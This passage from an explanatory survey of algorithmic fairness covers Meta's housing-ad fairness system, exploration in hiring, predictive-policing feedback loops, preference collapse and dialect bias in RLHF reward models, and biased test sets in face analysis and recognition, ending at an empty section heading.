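A reinforcement learner then raises or lowers the ad's bid for each user. Its state is an embedding of the user's past behaviour and a record of which groups have seen the ad too few times. Its reward is the number of new views by groups that were behind minus the number by groups that were ahead. If men are behind and the next ten views go to seven men and three women, the reward is 4. The learner never receives an individual's race or gender as an input, so it can succeed only if the embedding contains information about them, much as the applicants' embeddings did in the admissions experiment.

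In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% fell by 76% for gender and 54% for race under the best version of the system. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced that it had launched the system for US housing ads and planned to extend it to job and credit ads. A court was to supervise the system until June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*.

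Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported the first independent field test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of real ads. The ads in each pair differed only in whether they were declared as housing ads, which switches the system on. None was really for housing, because Meta rejects undeclared housing ads. In all 18 pairs tested for race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

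However, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of an ad for a hair product, which Facebook would otherwise show mostly to Black women, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. So the system sometimes narrowed the gap by reducing both groups' access.

The system also had little effect on ads declared as employment or credit, for which the settlement sets no targets. Without the system, 60–65% of the hair ad's viewers were Black. This share fell to about 43% when the researchers declared the ad as housing, but only to 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit.

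These figures come from small campaigns of $20 each. Imana and colleagues also had to estimate the eligible shares by averaging the audiences of the ads run with the system on. This assumes that the system works as intended and may make it look better than it is. The fall in reach doesn't depend on that estimate.

The new reward can still hide unequal delivery, because it counts views instead of people. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. The settlement's targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size, and allow 19% of larger housing ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would leave 79% of all views uncorrected. They found no evidence that Meta does this, but the settlement wouldn't prevent it. They also tested splitting an ad's budget,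 which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so fairer delivery doesn't have to shrink the audience this much.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

Instead of trying random actions now and then, a learner can explore by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, such as

score = estimated reward + c / √n

where n is the number of past trials and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose 12% of 10,000 past applicants from well-known colleges proved worth hiring, compared with 10% of 100 applicants from unfamiliar ones. With c = 0.5, the scores are 12.5% and 15%, so the program interviews more people from the unfamiliar colleges. If they do worse than expected, the bonus shrinks as the evidence accumulates, and the program returns to the others.

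*Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this idea by Danielle Li and colleagues on 88,666 applications to a large US company. The exploring algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected for interview, and its selections were also more likely to be hired. Supervised models raised the hiring rate too, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The test used past records, so the algorithm did not affect who was interviewed. It also measured quality by whether applicants were hired, a decision that could itself have been biased.

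Exploration can also harm people. If a clinic's program tries different doses to learn which works best, the patients it experiments on bear the risk. An uncertainty bonus directs more of these experiments towards groups with little data, so those groups may bear more of the risk, whereas in hiring the same bonus would give them more chances to interview.

### A fairness rule that trusts the reward

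Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted learners to be fair even while they are still learning, since a rejected applicant gains nothing from a better policy later. Their rule forbids a learner to favour an action unless its long-term value really is higher. For any two actions a and a′ in state s,

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then probability of a ≥ probability of a′

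Until an employer's program has enough data to show which of two groups of applicants is better, it must therefore choose between them at random. This requirement rules out most uncertainty bonuses, including the kind that helped Black and Hispanic applicants in Li's test.

The rule can make learning extremely slow. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a row of n states. Going right moves the learner one state along, and going left returns it to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, so a learner that hasn't seen that state must choose between them with equal probability. To reach the end, it must go right n − 1 times in a row. With 20 states, that takes about a million steps on average, while a learner not bound by the rule could get there in 19.

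The paper also proposes a weaker rule, which only forbids favouring an action over one that is better by more than a chosen amount. A learner can satisfy this rule much faster, because the number of steps it needs no longer grows exponentially with the number of states. That number still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the learner looks (10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99).

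A more basic limit is that the rule measures merit by the reward, so it can detect a learner that departs from the reward but not a bias in the reward itself. If the reward is for cheap clicks and an ad costs more to show to women, showing it to women has a lower value, and a system that favours men for this reason satisfies the rule. The rule would even forbid favouring women to compensate.

### Inequality from the policy and from the environment

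Two groups can also end up with different total rewards because the environment treats them differently. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, separate this from inequality that the learner's own decisions cause. They call an environment's dynamics fair if belonging to a group has no direct effect on the reward or the next state, once the current state and the action are fixed. The direct effect on the reward is

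Σ (average reward of group 1 in s after a − average reward of group 0 in s after a) × P(s, a | group 0)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and group 0 is the disadvantaged group.

For example, a driver in group 0 earns $10 for a short trip and $20 for a long one. Passengers tip drivers in group 1 an extra $2 for the same trips. The app gives group 0 long trips 40% of the time and group 1 long trips 70% of the time.

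| | Average earnings per trip |
|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $20 = $14 |
| Group 1 | 0.3 × $12 + 0.7 × $22 = $19 |
| Gap | $5 |
| Part caused directly by passengers' tips | $2 |
| Part caused by the different mix of trips | $3 |

Giving both groups the same mix of trips would remove $3 of the gap and leave $2. To remove the rest, the app would have to give group 0 more long trips than group 1 or pay group 0's drivers extra. Treating both groups equally is therefore not enough to produce equal outcomes when the environment is unfair, which is Deng and colleagues' main argument for compensating the disadvantaged group.

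The policy may not have caused the $3 difference either. Drivers in group 0 may live farther from the airport, where the long trips start. A developer also has to compare the groups' starting states to separate such existing differences from the effects of the app's decisions.

The calculation depends on what the recorded state includes. If drivers in group 1 have cleaner cars and the app doesn't record this, the $2 will look like prejudice among passengers. All of the paper's experiments are simulations, including one of an agency that sends staff to deal with problems such as rat infestations in two communities. When the researchers made the environment fair, the method correctly found almost no direct effect. In an unfair environment, an algorithm that used the method greatly reduced the gap between the groups but earned slightly less total reward. Since the simulated states contained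 everything relevant, these tests don't show how well the method works on real records.

### Predictive policing and feedback loops

An algorithm can also change the records it learns from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day, the algorithm sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds one more. After 100 days, the counts are 160 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%, although the amount of crime was the same in both districts throughout. Predictive policing programs don't usually use reinforcement learning, but their actions also affect the data that guides their later actions.

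In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and simulated where it would have sent patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although survey-based estimates put drug use at about the same level in both groups. When they assumed that patrols raised recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

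Sending patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme, but Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved in 2017 that it doesn't solve the problem. If two districts have equal crime, their expected shares of the records stay at 60% and 40%, so the policy never corrects the original error. If one district has slightly more crime, its share eventually approaches 100%.

Their correction is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. The more likely the police were to visit a district, the less likely an incident found there is to enter the records. In the example, a patrol visits the first district with a probability of 60%, and an incident it finds there is recorded with a probability of 40%. In the second district, these figures are reversed. Each district therefore gains an average of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 recorded incidents a day. After 100 days, the records would show about 84 incidents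 in the first district and 64 in the second, and over time each district's share would approach 50%.

The correction works only if patrols sometimes visit each district. If they always go to the one with the higher count, the records stay at 60 and 40. The correction also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice and record an offence in either district. If officers search more people in one district, the records will still exaggerate its crime.

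Ensign and colleagues found that crime reports from residents don't remove the feedback loop, but they weaken it because they don't depend on where police patrol. A randomised trial in Los Angeles had a less alarming result. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler compared days when police followed an algorithm's predictions with days when they followed an analyst's, and reported in 2018 that the racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but their trial used real patrols. Reports from residents may help explain the result, because the trial concerned burglary and car crime, which victims often report, whereas police find most drug offences by looking for them.

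In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 places in the United States and found that the software predicted more crime in neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. This finding does not show how much of the pattern came from a feedback loop, and the runaway loop has been shown only in mathematics and simulation.

### Lending rules with delayed effects

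Actions can change people's circumstances as well as the records about them. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a lending rule that looks generous today can make later loans harder to get for borrowers who default.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a score and a default takes away 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

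75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. In a group of 100 people, 40 would repay with a probability of 90% and 60 with a probability of 40%. A bank that lends only to the safer 40 raises the group's average score by 21 points. If a fairness rule makes the bank approve 80 people, to match the approval rate of a richer group, it also lends to 40 people who will probably default. The group's average score then falls by 3 points.

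Lydia Liu and colleagues proved in 2018 that common fairness rules can cause this kind of harm, even where a bank seeking only profit would have helped the group. But when a cautious bank refuses many people who would probably repay, a rule that makes it lend to them raises the group's scores. Liu and colleagues used real US credit scores, but they assumed how scores would respond to loans and looked only one step ahead, and no lender tested the rules on customers.

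Reinforcement learning can take delayed effects into account, but only if the reward includes them. A bank rewarded only for this year's profit has no reason to protect a borrower's future credit score, whatever its discount factor.

### People missing from simulated streets and homes

Developers often train robots and self-driving cars in simulators, where mistakes injure nobody. They also choose which kinds of people the simulator includes. Suppose every simulated pedestrian walks at 1.3 metres per second, and so crosses a ten-metre road in under eight seconds. A car that learns to set off nine seconds after a pedestrian starts crossing gets the full reward. On a real street, an old man walking at 0.8 metres per second would still be in front of the car. Changing the reward for collisions wouldn't help, because no simulated pedestrian is slow enough to be hit.

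In 2021, Jimuyang Zhang, Eshed Ohn-Bar and colleagues built a driving simulator that includes pedestrians with wheelchairs and other mobility aids, because ordinary datasets contain so few. Adding only typical members of a group may not be enough. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian expert on inclusive design, has described testing several models for self-driving vehicles with the example of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models selected actions that would have run her over. After training on more examples of people in wheelchairs, they did the same with greater confidence, probably because nearly all of those people moved forwards. This was an informal test without published data, but it shows how more data can increase a model's confidence in an average that doesn't fit everyone.

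Results from a simulator also tend to be too favourable. In simulation, Meta's ad system reduced the share of ads above the 10% limit by 92% for gender and 68% for race, compared with 76% and 54% on its real platforms. Timmaraju and colleagues say the difference arose partly because the simulator didn't reproduce ad auctions perfectly.

Robots that learn from people can pick up social habits along with useful skills. In learning from demonstration, a robot watches a task several times and keeps what stays the same. *Learning in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* explains that teachers should vary the irrelevant details so that only the significant parts remain constant. If everyone the robot watches gives men more room than women on a pavement, that difference also stays constant, and the robot may learn it as part of walking politely. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward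 from observed behaviour, could produce a reward for giving men more room.

Juana Valeria Hurtado, Laura Londoño and Abhinav Valada argued in 2021 that robots that imitate how people move could repeat discrimination and segregation, for instance by keeping different distances from women and men. They propose a second stage of learning in which a robot checks its behaviour for such differences and corrects them. Their argument rests on case studies, not on measurements of robots among the public, so the risk is plausible but its frequency is unknown.

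*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a way to measure bias, taken from work by Zhu and colleagues on assistance robots. It compares how often a robot ignores a person, keeps an uncomfortable or dangerous distance, or serves someone else first. The score for each problem is the difference in its probability between people inside and outside a group. If a robot in a care home ignores 25% of calls from residents with speech impairments and 10% of calls from others, the score is 0.15. To calculate the score, someone has to record which residents belong to which group. A robot that judged this itself from faces or voices could misclassify the people the check is meant to protect.

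## Whose preferences does training on human feedback teach?

Nobody can write a formula for a tactful or helpful answer, so chatbot developers usually fit a reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot's behavior depends on who the annotators were, and training can exaggerate their preferences.

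### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

The developer adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. As with majority votes on labels, the result is the same whether the other 20% belong to a group that would always choose B or are careless people who would normally choose A.

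The policy, which is the language model itself, then learns to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for the kinds of answers it has learned from, and without a penalty the policy may drift towards strange answers that score well by mistake. The weight β sets how strong the penalty is. For any two answers, the best possible policy satisfies

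final odds of A over B = starting odds × exp[(r_A − r_B) / β]

Direct preference optimization aims for the same policy without a reward model, so the same arithmetic applies.

### How a majority view can become nearly the only view

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and 80% of annotators prefer A.

| Penalty weight β | Final odds of A over B | How often the policy gives A |
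|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% |

With no penalty at all, a majority of 51% is enough for the policy to give A every time.

The result also depends on the starting odds. With β = 1, a model that gives A 90% of the time before training gives it 97% of the time afterwards. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 4%, even though most annotators prefer A. A view that is rare in the corpus can therefore stay rare after training on feedback that favours it.

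Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also looked for it in two small open models. Given two sampled answers to the same prompt, the starting model often put almost all of the probability on one, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a long answer is the product of many word probabilities and is therefore tiny, so some of the imbalance may have little to do with opinions.

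Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety. The policy maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), where r(y) is the reward for answer y and π(y) is the probability the policy gives it. If the reward model prefers one of two answers 80% of the time, the policy then learns to choose it 80% of the time, whatever the starting model's odds. But models trained this way sometimes wrote nonsense, because meaningless strings of words far outnumber sensible answers, so the researchers applied the bonus only to answers that the starting model considered reasonably likely. This reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. Because the measure compares the policy with the reward model rather than with people, it can't detect a reward model that misrepresents some groups.

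### Who the annotators are

In 2022, OpenAI described the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) summarises them as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older.

Most collections of human preferences since then have been released without the annotators' demographics, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). Researchers therefore mostly have to test a finished reward model to see whose language and opinions it scores highly.

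### Reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from a standard benchmark. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers used grammar and spelling rules to convert all three texts into African American English, then checked whether the better answer still got the higher score.

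All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the texts were in Standard American English, but scored an answer that revealed a PIN higher in the dialect version ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"). African American English was scarce in the preference data, which may explain part of the drop.

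When the same answer was written in both varieties, all 17 models scored the standard version higher on average. Results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their standard equivalents. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

Neither comparison is ideal. The human-written texts had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot answers. The converted texts may sound unnatural, since speakers of the dialect had rated earlier texts produced with the same spelling rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A low score could therefore partly reflect odd writing. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang changed the dialect of the question but not of the answer, and the effects on reward were small and went in both directions.

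All 17 models gave a higher score to an answer in Standard American English even when the question was in African American English. Training with such a reward would teach a chatbot not to reply in the user's dialect, though some users may prefer that it doesn't. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is more clearly harmful because it makes the reward a worse guide to which answer is helpful or safe.

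### Conflicting results from opinion surveys

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. The reward model scored each possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. The agreement between a model and a group is

agreement = average over questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

where N is the number of options and the distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the group's.

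The seven models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave similar results, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The groups they matched best included people from the American South and people with less formal education. The rankings were very consistent for income (0.91) and less so for education (0.42), so the finding about education is weaker. Prompts that told a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect and often made the match worse. Results varied more on tests of stereotypes, where one model regularly scored stereotyped sentences highest and several others showed no such preference.

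These results seem to contradict those of Santurkar and colleagues, who asked nine language models 1,498 questions from the same series of surveys. Models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The table shows the agreement scores for two of OpenAI's models.

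| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with feedback training) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Agreement fell for all four groups, but least for liberals and people with high incomes. The two models may differ in more than feedback training. A feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, behaved much like the pretrained ones, so feedback training does not always cause the shift.

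Part of the conflict may come from how these studies measure agreement. Suppose a model has no opinion and splits its answers 50/50 on every yes-or-no question. If one group splits 55/45 and another 80/20, the agreement scores are 0.95 and 0.70, and the model appears to share the first group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 43 language models. After they averaged over different orders of the options, the models' answers were split almost evenly, and the models seemed to agree most with the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. In the American surveys, those groups included people with low incomes and moderates, which were also the groups that pretrained models matched best in Santurkar and colleagues' study.

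Elle's result could have the same cause. The percentages calculated from a reward model's scores depend on the scale of those scores. Scores of 0.1 and 0 become 52% and 48%, while scores of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%. A model with a narrow range of scores would therefore look closest to groups whose opinions are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test reward models, so this is only a possible explanation.

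It fits text-davinci-003 less well, because that model put over 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, but not the disagreement within those groups. This is consistent with preference collapse, but OpenAI has not published enough about the training to establish the cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift could be an artefact of the models' tendency to choose certain answer positions or labels, such as "A". However, Santurkar and colleagues found similar results when they changed the order of the options.

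The studies also differ in that Elle tested open reward models, while Santurkar and colleagues tested language models, mostly from a company whose annotators and reward models are private. A language model doesn't always pick up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind Starling, an open chatbot, on 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views in a 2023 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.85). But the Starling chatbot ranked countries much like other models built on the same pretrained model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that its training prompts don't cover.

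### Effects on countries and dialects

Ryan and colleagues also compared nine versions of two pretrained models, Llama 2 and Mistral, at different stages of post-training. In one test, a model had to guess a secret word from a conversation in which one player gave hints. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before post-training, accuracy was about 5% to 8%, with a gap of about 1 percentage point between dialects. Post-training improved accuracy for all three but widened the gap to as much as 17.1 points.

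Most of this gap appeared before preference training. When one version of Mistral learned to imitate example answers, accuracy rose by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English. Preference training then changed the results much less.

The researchers also compared the models' answers to 245 opinion questions with those of people in seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but afterwards it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The gap in favor of Americans grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese people, but changed little relative to Germans or Australians. The other models showed similar trends. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' objection applies here too, because they found the same link with evenly divided answers in international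 surveys.

Some effects were beneficial. The chatbots' makers intended to train them for English, but reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested. One set of example answers was 13.1% non-English, which probably explains much of the improvement.

### Asking more people

A developer can also recruit a wider range of annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can study disagreements between people instead of averaging their ratings. The sample includes a group of 300 people from the United States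 and another of 300 from the United Kingdom, each selected to resemble the country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. The full sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in a chatbot. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which scored 54 on average. A single reward therefore seems easier to defend for accuracy than for values.

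Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants to compare four kinds of Llama-based chatbot without knowing which was which.

| Version | How often participants preferred its first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on all PRISM ratings, with adjustments for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on all PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| No extra training, but with a description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% |

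Training on the pooled ratings gave most of the benefit. After full conversations, participants rated the version tailored to each person only 1.5 points higher out of 100 than the pooled one. This is encouraging for developers who want one model for everyone, but it doesn't show that the raters' diversity caused the improvement, because no version was trained on as many ratings from a narrow group. Some groups could also have gained nothing even though the average rose. The versions trained on ratings wrote longer answers, which participants tended to prefer, and accounting for length removed much of the pooled version's advantage.

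### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

A wider pool of annotators doesn't stop different preferences from being merged into one if the developer still fits a single reward model to everybody. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued that a single reward model can't represent diverse preferences. They proposed learning a separate reward model for each cluster of people with similar preferences, then training the policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

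The invented scores below show the difference. Answers A and B each take one side of a dispute, and answer C explains both sides.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80% of people) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Minority (20%) | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Weighted average | 8.2 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Lowest group score | 1 | 2 | 7 |

A policy that maximises the average score gives answer A, while one that maximises the lowest group score gives answer C. Compared with A, answer C lowers the majority's score by 2 points and raises the minority's by 6.

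The method compares scores between groups, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't put those scores on a common scale, because its predictions depend only on the gaps between answers' scores. Adding 10 to all of the minority's scores would leave its preferences the same, but answer A would then have the highest minimum score across the groups. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. They also have to decide which groups count, or let an algorithm find clusters that may not match any social group.

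### When the majority should prevail

Matching the full range of opinion is not always a good aim. If 80% of annotators want a chatbot to refuse to write racist insults, a policy that writes them 20% of the time represents opinion accurately but is worse than one that always refuses. The same problem arises with questions of fact, where the 20% may be wrong. Santurkar and colleagues themselves warn against treating agreement with every group as a goal, since it could mean reproducing racist views. An objective that protects the worst-off group has a similar weakness, because people who enjoy abuse would count as badly off whenever the chatbot refused to provide it.

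This is a good argument for letting some preferences win completely, but it doesn't show that the majority's should always win. Most annotators might like a joke that demeans a small group. People may also choose answers that are bad for them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on people's ratings made the chatbots more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rated conversations with these traits higher. A developer therefore needs some standard other than popularity, such as accuracy or protection from abuse, to decide when one answer should dominate and when the model should reflect disagreement.

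### Rewards from other models and automatic checks

When a language model rather than a person compares the answers, its preferences shape the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reviews research up to April 2025 and describes models that favour their own writing or choose an answer because of its position in the list. Three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied learned from GPT-4's preferences, and their opinions also moved towards American ones. Some of that shift may have come from the example answers, but feedback from a model did not prevent it. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may inherit values from the pretraining corpus regardless of who or what supplies the comparisons.

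Asking a model to imitate a range of people doesn't fully solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues repeated the *PRISM-X* experiment with simulated participants, giving GPT-4o each person's demographics and description of their values. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions but identified an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The figure rose to 40% when GPT-4o had access to that person's conversations. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated annotators could therefore reflect average opinion fairly well while misrepresenting many individuals.

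Automatic checks avoid annotators' tastes more directly. A program that compares a number with the known solution scores it the same way whatever the user's dialect or politics. But somebody still chooses the problems and the language they are written in. If 99% of the problems are in Standard American English and 1% are in African American English, solving 1 percentage point more of the Standard American English problems raises the average reward by 0.99 points. Solving 10 percentage points more of the African American English problems raises it by 0.1, so training only weakly favors closing a gap between the dialects.

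Pan and colleagues also point out that such checks work only for particular kinds of task. No program can check whether a chatbot has described a religion fairly or given a grieving person good advice. For answers like these, developers still rely on the preferences of people or of models that stand in for them.

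## How can the design of tests hide or misstate bias?

Developers train many versions of a model, test them and keep those that score best. If the test can't detect a gap between groups, this process doesn't favour versions with a smaller gap.

Averaging is the simplest way to hide a gap. A model that is 99% accurate on 80% of a test set and 70% accurate on the rest has an overall accuracy of

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70% = 93.2%

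Choosing between versions by this average favours the larger group, just as minimising the average error does in training.

Reporting each group's score separately helps only if the test includes enough people from each group. If the model's true accuracy for a group is 70% and the test includes 50 people from that group, the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere between 57% and 83%.

### Gender Shades

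Face analysis is a well-known case in which test sets hid a gap in accuracy between groups. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long a standard test of face recognition, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience, two newer test sets, had lighter skin.

They then built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new set, compared with 4.4% of IJB-A.

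The researchers used it to test three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The table shows the percentage of people each program misclassified. The last column is a calculation that applies the same error rates to IJB-A's mix of people.

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone | Everyone, with IJB-A's mix |
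|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

With IJB-A's mix, each program would appear to make less than half as many errors. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of people with darker skin, and nearly all of those it got wrong were women.

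Differences in photo quality between countries don't seem to explain the gap. The South African photographs were consistent in pose and lighting and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's program still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them, and nobody else.

*Gender Shades* measured only the programs' outputs. The companies did not disclose their training data, so the study could not establish why the error rates differed, a limit that *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) also points out. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the direct cause, because it can correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data. Microsoft's later improvement supports scarcity as a cause. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and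 the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the company quickly made its program far more accurate for Black women by balancing its data.

### US government tests of face recognition

Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US standards institute NIST has tested it on a much larger scale, and its 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million government images of 8.49 million people.

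In the continuing tests described in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, then compares photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth to see how often the algorithm wrongly matches them. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reported that an algorithm from 2023 made about one false match in 16,000 comparisons of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

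More accurate algorithms also have large gaps. According to the Federation's summary of NIST's figures from March 2025, the ten best performers had a false match rate that was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. The best performer's rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Such extreme ratios are less reliable because they compare two small groups, and because photographs with the wrong name attached may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. Some companies have narrowed their relative gaps within two or three years, while others' gaps have stayed the same or grown.

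The consequences also depend on who is in the database. When police search for a face, the program compares it with every stored photograph, so the expected number of false matches is roughly the number of people in the database times the false match rate. In an example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of one in 10 million. If false matches occur only within a group, 1,000 searches for each group will produce about 200 false matches for the first and 8 for the second.

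The demographic makeup of a database can affect false alarm rates, which makes results from one database hard to apply to another. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), one algorithm produced false alarms about 200 times as often in searches for East Asian women as in searches for Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which could explain a small part of that difference. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a gap of this size is not inevitable.

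NIST's images resemble passport and border photographs, but police often search with blurry pictures from security cameras. Errors are more common with these pictures, and the gap between groups is harder to measure. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after mistaken face matches in the United States.

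### *Lost in Simulation*

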